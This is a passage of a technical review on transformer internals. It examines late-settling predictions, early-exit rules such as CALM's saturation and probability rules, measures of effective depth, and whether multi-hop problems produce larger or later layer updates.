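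Lu and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment shows this effect. After they trained Qwen2.5-7B on short solutions, it wrote formulas and code with few explanations. Its Ω per token rose in mathematics and code, while its accuracy fell. They attribute the rise to the loss of easy filler words. The same explanation could account for some of the difference between CoNaLa and APPS. Comparing the five difficulty levels within MATH, with separate results for words, numbers and symbols, would better test whether Ω measures difficulty.

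### Late settling and close competition

A prediction can settle late because several words fit almost equally well. After "My favourite colour is", a model might give "blue" a probability of 31% and "green" 30%. Small changes in the last few layers could repeatedly switch which word ranks higher, although neither word requires a long computation.

Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024) found in *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* that low confidence often reflects an open prompt, meaning one that many words could continue. They asked GPT-2 XL to complete 330 English idioms and measured −log P, where P is the final probability of the word it chose. This averaged 0.43 for right answers and 1.91 for wrong ones, or typical probabilities of about 65% and 15%, and the measure separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.92. But the least confident answers came from short,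 open prompts made up of common words, while the most confident came from longer prompts that strongly implied a particular word. Brothers and colleagues note that the measure can't distinguish low confidence caused by an open prompt from low confidence caused by a lack of knowledge.

Hu's settling layer depends only on which token is on top, so when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change in probability that swaps them in the last layer makes the token count as late. The deep-thinking measure handles a simple tie better. If the probabilities of two words change from 49/51 to 51/49, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only about 0.0003 bits, far below the threshold. When many words are plausible, however, a token could still settle late by this measure because the model takes many layers to work out the whole spread of probabilities, even if it found a good candidate much earlier.

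HyperLens works least well on ties. If K is 1 and the final distribution is split evenly between two words, confidence is only 50% at the last layer. Every layer in the sum with that split, including the last, adds 0.5 to Ω, even if the model reached the split early and never changed it. Ω therefore depends on both how late a model becomes confident and how confident it ends up.

One could separate effort from competition by comparing tokens with the same final entropy and the same gap between the top two words. If predictions still settled later on harder questions, close competition would be a less likely explanation. Chen and colleagues compare their ratio with several measures of confidence but don't hold confidence constant, and Lu and colleagues don't control for final confidence either.

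Neither study compares its measure with the size of individual updates. Chen and colleagues come closest with a variant that replaces the divergence with one minus the cosine similarity between the stream at each layer and the final stream. This reflects how far all the remaining updates together turn the stream. For gpt-oss 120B at its medium reasoning level, the variant's correlation with accuracy was 0.63 on AIME 2025 and 0.17 on HMMT 2025, another maths competition. The original measure's correlations were 0.87 and 0.90.

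This suggests that accuracy is more closely related to the change in the prediction than to the change in the stream's direction. But Chen and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.5 for both. The cosine variant therefore counts a stream as settled once it is within 60° of its final direction, which has no particular connection to a divergence of 0.5 bits. This variant might have done better with a different threshold.

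## Whether a model can stop computing when updates become small

Many predictions stop changing before the last layer, so a model could save time by producing a token at that point and skipping the remaining layers, a method called early exit. But knowing for certain that a prediction has settled requires running the remaining layers, so an early-exit rule has to rely on what the model has computed so far. One possible sign is a small latest update. If small updates reliably meant that the prediction had settled, a rule based on them would skip many layers with little loss of accuracy.

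### Three rules for when to exit

Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (CALM), introduced a rule of this kind for text generation and compared it with two others. Their main model was an 8-layer version of T5, in which an encoder reads the input and a decoder writes the output. Only the decoder exits early. After each decoder layer, CALM computes a confidence score. If the score reaches a threshold, the output matrix converts the current stream into a token and the remaining layers don't run. Each rule uses a different score:

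- The probability rule applies the output matrix at the current layer and takes the gap between the two highest probabilities. If they are 0.70 and 0.20, the score is 0.50.
- The saturation rule takes the cosine between the streams at successive layers. This is one minus the cosine score, so the rule exits at the first layer that barely turns the stream.
- The classifier rule passes the current stream to a small linear classifier, trained to predict whether the top token already matches the last layer's choice.

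The saturation rule needs very little arithmetic, but the probability rule has to multiply by the output matrix, which has a row for every token in the vocabulary. In GPT-2 XL, this matrix has about 80 million entries, while a layer has about 31 million weights, so checking the probabilities takes more arithmetic than running two more layers. But the next layer can start while the check is running. In one CALM test, the probability rule more than doubled the decoder's arithmetic and still made the whole model 1.4 times as fast.

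Early exit also leaves gaps for later tokens, which attend to earlier ones at every layer. A token that exits at layer 2 has no stream at layer 3. CALM fills the gap by copying the token's last stream into the skipped layers. To measure the harm from copying, Schuster and colleagues used an oracle, a rule that is given the full model's output token in advance and exits at the first layer that predicts it. On news summaries, the oracle used 1.53 layers per token. Its summaries scored 38.24 for overlap with human-written ones, compared with 38.32 for the full model's.

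The three practical rules fell far short of this. Schuster and colleagues set each rule's threshold so that, with 95% confidence, the average difference from the full model's output stayed within a chosen limit on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how many of the 8 decoder layers each rule used on average.

| Task | Allowed difference | Probability rule | Saturation rule | Classifier rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
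| Summaries | 0.10 | 5.73 | 8.00 | 7.16 |
| Summaries | 0.25 | 2.62 | 7.97 | 4.51 |
| Translation | 0.10 | 3.35 | 7.68 | 5.50 |
| Translation | 0.25 | 1.76 | 2.84 | 2.97 |
| Question answering | 0.10 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 2.59 |
| Question answering | 0.25 | 1.03 | 2.00 | 1.37 |

The probability rule used the fewest layers in every row. The saturation rule saved almost nothing on summaries. It did much better on question answering, where it exited at layer 2, the earliest layer at which it can compare two streams. The answers average 5 tokens and the summaries 82, so an early mistake in an answer has less text to affect.

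The saturation rule, which chooses each token's depth by update size, also often did worse than using the same number of layers for every token.

### How sensitive the saturation rule is

Lioubashevski and colleagues tested the probability and saturation rules on GPT-2 XL, a model not trained to exit early. They measured how often it predicted the next token correctly in 100 news articles. The table compares the rules at thresholds that gave similar speedups. A speedup of 1.5 means the model used two thirds of its layers.

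| Speedup | Probability threshold | Accuracy | Saturation threshold | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1.49 | 0.60 | 29.6% | 0.986 | 25.6% |
| About 1.28 | 0.80 | 33.6% | 0.988 | 30.6% |
| About 1.13 | 0.94 | 35.9% | 0.990 | 35.3% |

The probability rule was more accurate at each speed, though the difference almost disappeared when both rules skipped few layers. The paper's summary gives the opposite impression because it lists the highest accuracy each rule reached, 37.5% for saturation and 35.9% for probability. The saturation rule reached 37.5% at a speedup of 1.003, when it skipped almost no layers. Lioubashevski and colleagues didn't test the probability rule above a threshold of 0.94, where it still skipped about 11% of the layers.

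These speedups count only layers and leave out the computation needed to apply the output matrix. The test also ran the skipped layers anyway to give later tokens the usual streams, so its results don't include any harm from copying.

The test used saturation thresholds between 0.986 and 0.995. Across that range, the share of layers skipped falls from about a third to 0.3%. The probability rule is far less sensitive to its threshold. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.94 reduces the share from 45% to 11%.

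Some of this sensitivity comes from the units, because the cosine changes very little at small angles. If updates are perpendicular to the stream, cosines of 0.986 and 0.995 correspond to turns of 9.6° and 5.7°, or relative update sizes of 0.17 and 0.10. Even in these units the range is narrow, and an error of a few hundredths in the relative update size would make the difference between skipping many layers and almost none.

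This may have put the saturation rule at a disadvantage in CALM, where Schuster and colleagues searched for thresholds in steps of about 0.05. If the useful range in T5 was as narrow as in GPT-2 XL, the search could have skipped it by going from 0.95 to 1. T5's range may be wider, since it has only eight layers and probably turns the stream further at each one. The other two rules also benefited from a threshold that became more lenient as the text got longer, which the saturation rule didn't use.

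Bajpai and Hanawal (2025), in *Beyond Greedy Exits*, point out that the probability rule can also fail, because an early layer can give a wrong answer a high probability and a threshold chosen on one dataset may not suit another. They train a separate estimator of how reliable the probabilities are and adjust the threshold while the model is in use. *SimLens for Early Exit in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses the predicted distribution rather than changes in the stream, and exits when the distribution from a trained linear readout has low enough entropy.

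### Why one small update is weak evidence

The saturation rule measures how much the last layer changed the residual stream, but whether it is safe to exit depends on what the remaining layers would do. The next 20 layers could together turn the stream by 35° even if the cosine similarity between each layer's input and output were 0.99, provided each update pointed in a new direction.

A small update may also be followed by a much larger one. In the simplified example based on Hinostroza and colleagues' proof, a model using a saturation rule would stop after the second layer's tiny update and skip the third layer, which amplifies that update into the correct answer. Each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights, so a small update at one layer doesn't imply a small update at the next, whereas it can in a looped model that repeats the same block.

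Massive activations create a similar risk. They can keep the cosine above every threshold in the GPT-2 XL test even when a layer replaces all the other content, so a model like Llama 2 7B could exit much too soon at the first full stop or line break. Massive activations can't explain the GPT-2 XL results, because GPT-2 has them only at the first token.

Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found small changes at layers far from a finished prediction. They studied LLaDA-8B, which starts with masked text and fills it in over many passes. On ten maths problems, the cosine similarity between the hidden states of neighbouring layers averaged 0.93, but early layers had little ability to predict the final tokens. They conclude that most layers make limited corrections, which doesn't mean the layers are idle. A cosine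 of 0.93 is an angle of about 22°, so a threshold suited to GPT-2 XL couldn't be reused for LLaDA-8B without adjustment.

The stream can also keep changing after the right token ranks first. *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* (2025) compared the stream at the oracle's exit layer with the final stream. Both gave the same token, but their cosine similarity was considerably lower in larger models and on tasks with longer outputs. A saturation rule could therefore keep running layers that no longer affect the top token.

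Those later changes can still affect the tokens that follow. In the same work, exiting with the oracle and copying the streams lowered the quality score on short dialogue summaries by 0.67 points for a small T5 and 1.24 for a large one. On a dataset of longer summaries, the score fell by 7.99 points. The oracle always chose the token that the full model would have chosen from the same streams, so copying caused the drop. CALM's finding that copying is almost harmless doesn't seem to hold for larger models and longer texts.

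Glavas, Chataoui and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic layer selection in decoder-only transformers*, tested whether a trained controller could extract a better signal from the stream. They gave each layer of OPT-1.3B a linear controller that determined whether each token skipped that layer. Controllers that received the token's stream did no better than controllers that received a constant input, which can only learn how often to skip each layer. This doesn't rule out a signal in the size of the update, because a linear controller can't compute a vector's length and never receives the previous layer's stream.

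Glavas and colleagues also found that when a model runs only some of its layers, the final residual stream stays closer to the full model's if those layers are spread evenly through the network than if they are the first ones. They then used an oracle to select, for each prompt, the best-scoring output from the full 24-layer model and versions that ran 12, 8 or 4 layers. The selected outputs matched the full model's average score with an average of 5.6 layers per prompt. But because the selection used the answers' actual scores, some of the gain comes from picking a shallow model's answers that scored well by chance. The 4-layer version alone scored much lower than the full model (0.249 against 0.342).

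### Exiting with knowledge of the final layer

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, asked how much computation newer models could save if the exit rule could use the final layer's output. Their method compares each layer with the final one, whereas the saturation rule compares each layer with the previous one. For every token, it runs the whole network, applies the output matrix to each layer's stream, and finds the first layer whose logits are similar enough to the final ones. It then outputs that layer's top token.

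They measured similarity as the cosine between the two lists of logits. For each model and dataset, they chose the threshold that let the model skip the most layers without lowering accuracy by more than five percentage points.

| Model | MMLU accuracy, full model | MMLU accuracy, early exit | Layers skipped on MMLU | Layers skipped on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41% | 38% | 4.69% | 2.13% |
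| Llama 3 8B | 54% | 52% | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76% | 73% | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24% | 24% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3 8B | 41% | 39% | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 74% | 69% | 7.26% | 4.48% |

For Llama 3 8B, a saving of 0.18% equals one layer for every 17 tokens. Wei and colleagues conclude that early exit has become less useful as models have improved, although gpt-oss 20B is a clear exception. The result for Qwen2 7B on MMLU is hard to interpret, because guessing would also give an accuracy of about 24%. Each dataset also had only 100 prompts, so the permitted loss was five questions.

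An oracle could save more than these figures show. In *Early Exit Is a Natural Capability in Transformer-based Models*, Shan, Meng and colleagues (2024) used an oracle like CALM's, which exits at the first layer whose top token is right. In the chat version of Llama 2 7B, that layer averaged between 21 and 23 of 32 on translation, summarization and question answering. Exiting there would skip roughly a quarter to a third of the layers without changing the chosen tokens, as long as later tokens still had their full streams.

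The tasks differ, and some of the early matches may be coincidences that no practical rule could detect. But requiring all the logits to be similar is also stricter than necessary, because thousands of them belong to tokens the model won't choose. Wei and colleagues' results therefore show that this rule saves very little computation, but not that nearly every prediction depends on the last layers.

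They also tried an exit rule based on how similar the stream itself was to the final stream. On GSM8K, Qwen3 8B kept its accuracy at every threshold they tested but skipped few layers. In almost all the models, the similarity at a given layer varied little between inputs, so it seems to depend mostly on the model and the layer. This makes it of little use for judging whether a particular prediction has settled.

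This may explain why the saturation rule is so sensitive to its threshold. If the cosine between neighbouring layers also varies little between tokens, a threshold just above its usual value keeps almost every token from exiting, while one just below it makes most tokens exit at the same layer. The rule would then work much like a fixed depth for every token, which fits its poor results in CALM. But Wei and colleagues measured similarity to the final layer, not between neighbouring layers, and small differences between tokens could still contain some information.

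### Training a model to exit early

CALM's results come from a model trained for early exit. Schuster and colleagues applied the output matrix after every decoder layer and trained the model on a weighted average of the prediction errors, with weights proportional to the layer number. In an 8-layer decoder, the first seven layers therefore have 78% of the weight.

Ordinary training rewards only the final prediction, so a small update in a middle layer may mean only that the model hasn't started converting its information into a form the output matrix can use. Training every layer to predict the next token encourages the model to keep its best current prediction in that form at every layer. If the stream then stops changing, the prediction is more likely to have settled.

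The training probably also helps explain why CALM's oracle needed less than a fifth of the layers on news summaries, while Llama 2 7B needed about two thirds on the same dataset. But Schuster and colleagues had also trained T5 specifically for summarization, and its encoder had already processed the article before the decoder started.

*You Need Multiple Exiting* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) directly tested the effect of this training with a saturation rule, using a model for images and text with six encoder and six decoder layers. The rule suits the encoder because encoder layers don't produce token probabilities. The tasks were to judge whether an image supports a sentence and to write a caption. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches human-written ones.

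| | Judgement accuracy | Layers skipped | Caption score (CIDEr) | Layers skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no early exit | 89.2% | 0% | 146.7 | 0% |
| Early exit, every decoder layer trained to predict | 88.5% | 50% | 137.0 | 40% |
| Early exit without that training | 87.0% | 47% | 117.9 | 25% |

Without the extra training, the captions were much worse even though the model skipped fewer layers. The training made less difference to the judgements, probably because the model gives a single answer, so there are no later tokens for an error to affect.

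Even in the model with this training, the same kind of exit could be harmless for one input and damaging for another. On the judgement task, stopping the image encoder after about 2 layers left accuracy at 88.6%, but stopping the text encoder after about 3 lowered it to 79.5%. In captioning, where the text is only an instruction to write a caption, stopping the text encoder early made almost no difference, but stopping the image encoder early made the captions worse. How much the stream is still changing therefore doesn't show how much the task depends on the remaining layers.

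Training for early exit can also make the full model worse. Shan and colleagues applied it to BERT and RoBERTa, two models used to classify text. The output distributions at neighbouring layers became more alike, and exit rules based on those distributions identified the right exit layer more accurately. But on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, full-depth accuracy fell from 70.0% to 62.1% for BERT and from 72.6% to 67.9% for RoBERTa. On a test of whether film reviews are positive, it fell by only 1.0 and 0.2 points.

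Similar training also has an effect in newer language models. Wei and colleagues score each model from 0 to 1. For each possible exit layer, they combine the share of layers left to skip with that layer's similarity to the final layer, then average the results. LayerSkip, a version of Llama 3 8B trained for early exit, scored 0.54, compared with 0.46 for the ordinary version and 0.52 for Llama 2 7B. Models with similar scores can still differ in how many layers they can skip. Qwen3 8B scored 0.51, almost the same as Llama 2 7B, but on MMLU it could skip only 0.10% of its layers, compared with 4.69% for Llama 2.

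## Whether problems that need more steps produce larger or later updates

If problems that need more serial steps also need more layers, they might produce larger updates, or keep producing large ones until a later layer. To test this, researchers need problems with a known number of steps. They usually use multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts, like the earlier one about Mount Fuji. But a question with ten hops doesn't necessarily need ten serial steps.

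### How many layers a problem requires

The required depth of a problem is the smallest number of successive layers a given method needs to solve it. Suppose a story contains a chain of eight family relations. One method combines the first two, then combines the result with the third, and so on, which takes seven successive steps. Another method combines neighbouring pairs at the same time, reducing eight relations to four, then two, then one, in three rounds. For k relations, this method takes log₂ k rounds, rounded up.

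| Hops | Steps when adding one relation at a time | Rounds when combining pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 7 | 3 |
| 10 | 9 | 4 |

Going from 2 to 10 hops adds eight steps with the first method but only three rounds with the second.

Transformers are well suited to the second method because attention works on all tokens at once. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a task that looks purely serial. In its one-hop version, the model finds the previous occurrence of the current letter and outputs the letter after it. In "baebcabebdea", the current letter is the final "a", so the model outputs "b", the letter after the previous "a". The two-hop version repeats the search from that "b" and outputs "c", the letter after the previous "b".

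Sanford and colleagues built a transformer that solves k hops in ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, so two hops take three layers and ten hops take five. They also proved, assuming a well-known conjecture about parallel computation, that for long chains the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to log k unless the model is very wide. A recurrent network, which reads one token after another, needs at least k layers unless it is very wide.

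Small trained models came close to this limit. Four-layer models did well up to 4 hops, five-layer models up to 8, and six-layer models up to 16. Their attention patterns also resembled the steps of the construction.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) examines two other tasks. One is tracking a system with a fixed number of states through a series of changes, such as the order of five cups as someone shuffles them. The other is deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve either task for inputs of every length. Transformers can solve both if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

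The construction for the network task uses the same doubling idea. A path of at most eight steps leads from A to B if some point can be reached from A in at most four steps and B can be reached from that point in at most four more. The construction takes 2 layers for each doubling and 18 others, so 32 layers are enough for a network of 128 points. But it also needs n³ blank tokens as working space for n points, or more than two million for 128 points. The proof shows what a transformer's depth allows, but an ordinary language model would rarely have that much space.

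Merrill and Sabharwal also trained models with 6 to 24 layers on a version of the shuffling task. Each doubling of the sequence length required about 4.8 more layers. If each doubling of the number of hops required the same increase, going from 2 to 10 hops would take about 11 more layers, compared with 2 in the construction by Sanford and colleagues. The expected shift therefore depends heavily on how many layers a model needs for each round.

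### Why the number of hops can mislead

A model may also answer a multi-hop question without working through the hops in order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for intermediate answers inside GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B. They used MQuAKE, a dataset of questions with two to four hops, and kept only the questions where the model got both the final answer and each separate fact right. To read a token's stream, they copied it into another prompt and checked which name the model wrote.

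If a model works through the hops in order, the intermediate answers should appear at earlier layers than the final one. Llama 3 8B followed this order on two-hop questions, where the intermediate answer appeared at layer 4.6 on average, at the token that names the question's subject, and the final answer at layer 10.1, at the last token. But on four-hop questions, the final answer appeared at layer 4.2, before the first intermediate answer at layer 5.6.

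The researchers suggest that early layers recall many related facts at once and later layers select among them. The early answer could also be a guess based on how common that answer is. Readings from early layers are noisy, but the order on four-hop questions stayed the same after the researchers filtered out doubtful readings. Under either explanation, a correct answer to a four-hop question doesn't show that the model took four steps.

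*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) found something similar in CODI, a model that carries its intermediate reasoning in vectors instead of written words. On three-hop arithmetic problems, CODI formed both intermediate results. With four or more hops, most of these results were not visible, and the model mainly formed and refined one near the end of the chain.

Depth still limits what a model can do. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, cites evidence that models with too few layers fail some multi-hop tasks. But the number of hops only roughly predicts how many layers a particular question needs.

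### Depth scores on harder questions

Csordás and colleagues reasoned that if a model solves parts of a problem and combines the results, problems with more parts should give later layers more influence. They skipped layers, as in their earlier tests, and measured each layer's influence on later layers at later tokens. They then condensed the results into a depth score:

d = Σ ℓeℓ / Σ eℓ,

where eℓ is the influence of layer ℓ. If a four-layer model has influences of 4, 3, 2 and 1, its score is 2. If the influences are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the score is 3.

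They calculated the score for 20 random examples at each difficulty level of the MATH dataset and each number of hops in MQuAKE. The score didn't increase with difficulty or number of hops in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models they tested. They concluded that the models use the same amount of depth for every problem.

This is evidence against a large shift, but the test could easily have missed a small one. MQuAKE questions range only from two to four hops, so a model that combines facts in pairs needs just one more round for the longest questions than for the shortest. The depth score also leaves out most of what happens at the token where the model produces its answer. If late layers combine the facts there, the result affects the score only when later tokens use it.

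Csordás and colleagues also looked at individual prompts, replacing one token's stream with an average stream at each layer in turn. If a model worked through a sum from left to right, the numbers it used last should stay important until later layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, all the numbers were about equally important until the middle of the network. The researchers took this to mean that the model wasn't combining intermediate results. The result is evidence against left-to-right calculation, but a model that combined numbers in pairs would also use all of them in its first round. Only the tokens holding the combined results would have to stay important for longer.

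The same test gave a different result for models trained from scratch on arithmetic. Csordás and colleagues trained ordinary transformers and MoEUT, a model that reuses its layers, and in all of them later steps of a calculation used later layers. The effect was stronger in MoEUT, particularly when it was trained to predict only the answers and not the questions. They suggest that predicting the arbitrary numbers in a question takes up capacity the model could otherwise use to solve it. Training to predict only the answers raised accuracy on multiplication and division problems longer than those in the training data, from 41% to 48% for the ordinary transformer and from 36% to 63% for MoEUT.

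Further training of an existing model had much less effect. After 10,000 steps of arithmetic training, Llama 3.2 3B appeared to use more depth overall, but in individual prompts the change was mostly limited to the last one or two tokens before the answer.

Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that the results for the models trained from scratch are limited because they come from reading charts of four examples by eye. If these results hold more generally, an ordinary transformer can use later layers for later steps, and the lack of a shift in Llama 3.1 has more to do with its training than with its architecture.

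### Three measures of effective depth

In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang compared 12 Qwen2.5 models and their derivatives on HellaSwag (everyday text), GSM8K (school maths) and AIME 2024 (competition maths). They defined effective depth in three ways:

- the layer where the average cosine between the update and the stream changes from negative to positive
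- the layer where the KL divergence between the logit lens and the final prediction falls below half its maximum
- the layer where the overlap between the logit lens's top five tokens and the final top five first exceeds 0.3

The table gives the results for two of the models.

| Model and measure | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B (48 layers), cosine | 27 | 30 | 30 |
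| Qwen2.5 14B, KL divergence | 40 | 40 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, top five tokens | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B (28 layers), cosine | 17 | 16 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, KL divergence | 20 | 1 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, top five tokens | 23 | 23 | 24 |

On GSM8K, the effective depth of the smaller model is 1, 16 or 23 layers, depending on the measure. The value of 1 probably comes from an early dip in the KL divergence that happened to cross the threshold. Hu, Zhou and Zhang acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable, especially the two that use the logit lens.

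They concluded that effective depth stays largely the same as tasks get harder. The cosine measure is a partial exception, since it rose from HellaSwag to AIME in seven of the 12 models and fell in none. But its average was 25.5 layers on HellaSwag, 27.1 on GSM8K and 27.3 on AIME, so nearly all of the increase came between HellaSwag's everyday text and GSM8K's school maths. AIME's competition problems are much harder than GSM8K's, but they added only 0.2 layers. The small increase may therefore reflect the kind of text more than its difficulty.

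Hu, Zhou and Zhang also compared ordinary models with versions trained to write long chains of thought. The reasoning versions didn't have greater effective depth. They probably solve harder problems by writing more tokens rather than using more layers per token.

### Family stories with one-word answers

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, by Curth, Lawrence and colleagues at Microsoft Research, describes a more controlled test. The researchers generated 100 short stories for each number of hops from 2 to 10. Each sentence gives one family relation, such as "John has a sister named Elizabeth", and there are no irrelevant facts. The story ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", which the model has to continue with one of 14 single-token relation words. They tested pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families with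 up to 14 billion parameters.

They first applied the logit lens at the last token. From about two thirds of the way through each network, the lens gave relation words a high probability. In four of the larger models, including Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. In most smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for every story length, but these models did poorly on the task.

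The difference in the larger models fits the idea that longer chains need more layers. But the averages for long stories include many the models never solved, which could also make accuracy seem to rise later. The last layers can also complicate the comparison. On ten-hop stories, Phi-4-reasoning reached up to 50% accuracy at intermediate layers but only 10% at the last layer, where its top token was often a blank to fill in. Curth and colleagues think this happened partly because they didn't use the model's chat format.

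### Tracing information between tokens

Causal patching shows when a model moves information from one token to another. Curth and colleagues began with pairs of stories that differ in one relation, such as "brother" in the original and "father" in the modified version. Suppose the model answers "brother" to the original and "uncle" to the modified story. They ran the modified story again, but at one layer they replaced one token's stream with its stream from the original story. The remaining layers then ran as usual. If D is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one, then

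recovery = (D after patching − D in the modified story) / (D in the original story − D in the modified story),

with negative values set to zero. For example, if D is 4 in the original story, −4 in the modified story and 2 after patching, the recovery is 0.75.

Patching the changed word at the start of the network restores the original answer completely. Patching it at a later layer has less effect once other tokens have picked up the information. Patching the last token works only after the information has reached it. The model therefore combines information across tokens in the layers between where the effect of patching the changed word falls and where the effect of patching the last token rises.

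In most pretrained models, information left the changed word at earlier layers when the story was longer, so the models seemed to start combining facts sooner. The information also reached the last token sooner on average when the original stories contained only brothers and sisters, but not when the relations were more varied.

The brother-and-sister stories are a weak test of serial steps. If one "father" appears among the siblings, a model can find the unusual word in a single attention step, however long the story is. The stories with varied relations largely avoid this shortcut, and information still left the changed word at an earlier layer in the longer ones. But longer stories usually have more tokens after the changed word that could copy the information. Patching the word alone would then restore less of the answer, even if the model followed the same steps at the same layers.

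Here too, the number of hops is an imperfect measure of how many steps a story requires. The stories cover only three generations, so longer ones contain a higher share of siblings, and adding a sibling to the chain usually doesn't change the answer. A ten-hop story may therefore need fewer steps than its length suggests.

### Models trained on the stories

Curth and colleagues also trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories with up to ten hops. They replaced people's names in each story with random numbers so that the models couldn't memorise who was related to whom. They trained one group of models with LoRA, which adds a small number of trained weights to the existing model, here only in the attention sublayers, and trained all the weights in the other group.

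| | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on stories of 11–15 hops | Stayed high | Fell |
| Layer at which the logit lens finds the answer | Similar for all lengths | Later for longer stories |
| Layers that combine information across tokens | More for longer stories | More for longer stories, and more overall |
| GPT-2 XL's perplexity on Wikipedia text (14.2 before training) | 14.5 | Above 1,000 |

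In both groups, patching showed that the models started combining information earlier and finished later on longer chains. This is the study's best evidence that ordinary transformers can use more of their layers for longer problems. The logit lens missed this difference in the LoRA models, where it found the answers at about the same depth for every chain length.

The trained models did much of the computation before the last token. As they processed a story, they passed information about earlier relations to the tokens of later ones. This happened before the final sentence named the two people, so measurements at the last token alone would miss it.

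Curth and colleagues suggest that the models with fully trained weights failed on longer stories because they had already used all their layers for stories of up to ten hops. This explanation makes sense if a model adds one relation at a time. If it combined relations in pairs, 15 hops would take four rounds, just as 10 hops do, so a lack of layers wouldn't explain the failure.

These models also lost their ability to predict ordinary text, so they are a poor guide to how general language models behave. A general model needs its early layers to work out what the words mean, so it may not be able to use them to follow the chain.

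### Update size in the family stories

Curth and colleagues also directly tested whether longer chains produce larger updates. They measured relative update size and the cosine between the update and the stream, at the last token and averaged over all tokens in the story. They left the first quarter of the layers and the last layer out of their charts because updates there are so large that they would hide smaller differences.

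In the pretrained models, relative updates averaged over all tokens were slightly larger for longer chains in some middle and late layers, but updates at the last token, where the model has to give its answer, were not. The cosine showed no consistent pattern. In the pretrained Pythia and GPT-2 models, it was sometimes closer to zero for longer chains, which would suggest that the layers were writing more new content. In the other families, where there was a difference, it was usually closer to zero for shorter chains.

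The trained models showed a clearer difference, but in the direction of the updates rather than their length. In almost all of them, the cosine was markedly lower for longer chains. Curth and colleagues interpret this as more novel computation. It could also mean that the layers did less to strengthen an answer already in the stream, because the model reached the answer in a later layer or gave it a lower probability.

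We have no strong reason to expect an extra step to make an update longer. When a story is short, a late layer might write a vector of length 5 that strengthens the answer "daughter". When the story is longer, the same layer might write a vector, also of length 5, that represents an intermediate relation. A problem with more steps may need more layers to build on one another, but that doesn't determine how much each layer writes.

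### How averages can hide or create an effect

Curth and colleagues think that Hu, Zhou and Zhang found no difference between easy and hard tasks partly because they averaged over many tokens. Suppose an answer has 500 tokens, and a hard problem doubles the relative update size from 0.2 to 0.4 at five of them. The average rises by 1%, from 0.200 to 0.202. Ordinary differences in wording could easily change the average by more than that. HyperLens has the same problem.

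Averaging over tokens can also make updates look larger in longer problems when they aren't. In many models, the first token has a massive activation, so its relative update size is close to zero in the middle layers. If it is zero and every other token's is 0.2, the average is 0.192 in a story of 25 tokens and 0.198 in a story of 90 tokens. The longer story's updates appear 3% larger, although the first token's update and those of the other tokens are the same size in both stories. This could account for some of the small increase that Curth and colleagues found when they averaged over all tokens, and it would explain why they didn't see an increase at the last token.

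Averaging over examples can also hide where a model takes an extra step. If it completes the step at layer 30 for some stories and at layer 40 for others, the average curve may have a low, wide bump or none at all. Mixing right and wrong answers adds noise, because a model that answers wrongly may never have taken the extra step.

### What a decisive test would need

The relation between updates and serial steps matters more as models learn to solve harder problems without written reasoning that people can check. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) links this trend to better pretraining and some changes in architecture.

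A better test would compare prompts that differ only in the number of steps they require. For example, a prompt could describe four separate chains of people who pass parcels along, with ten links in each chain and all the sentences in random order, and then ask who ends up with the parcel that starts with a given person. The question has two hops if that person is two links from the end of the chain, and ten if they are ten links away. Changing one name in the question would change the number of hops but leave the prompt's length, the facts and even the answer the same. Four people never pass a parcel on, one in each chain, so the model couldn't find the answer just by looking for such a person. The names should be single tokens, and the researchers should assign them at random so that memorised facts don't help.

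Researchers could find the required depth by training small models with different numbers of layers on the same task, as Sanford and colleagues did, and recording the fewest layers that work for each number of hops. Varying the number of hops could also show which method a large model uses. If it combines pairs, going from 5 to 8 hops shouldn't add a round, but going from 8 to 9 should. If it follows one link at a time, each link should add a step.

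The comparison should include only questions the model can reliably answer. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models had to follow a link from one person to another and then give the second person's birth year. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and most of the models did little better. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, showed early signs of the ability. An average over the other models' updates would mostly reflect guessing. In the parcel task, a guess among the four last people would be right a quarter of the time, so researchers should keep only questions the model answers correctly across several orderings of the sentences. They should also compare answers given with similar confidence, since confidence can affect the updates.

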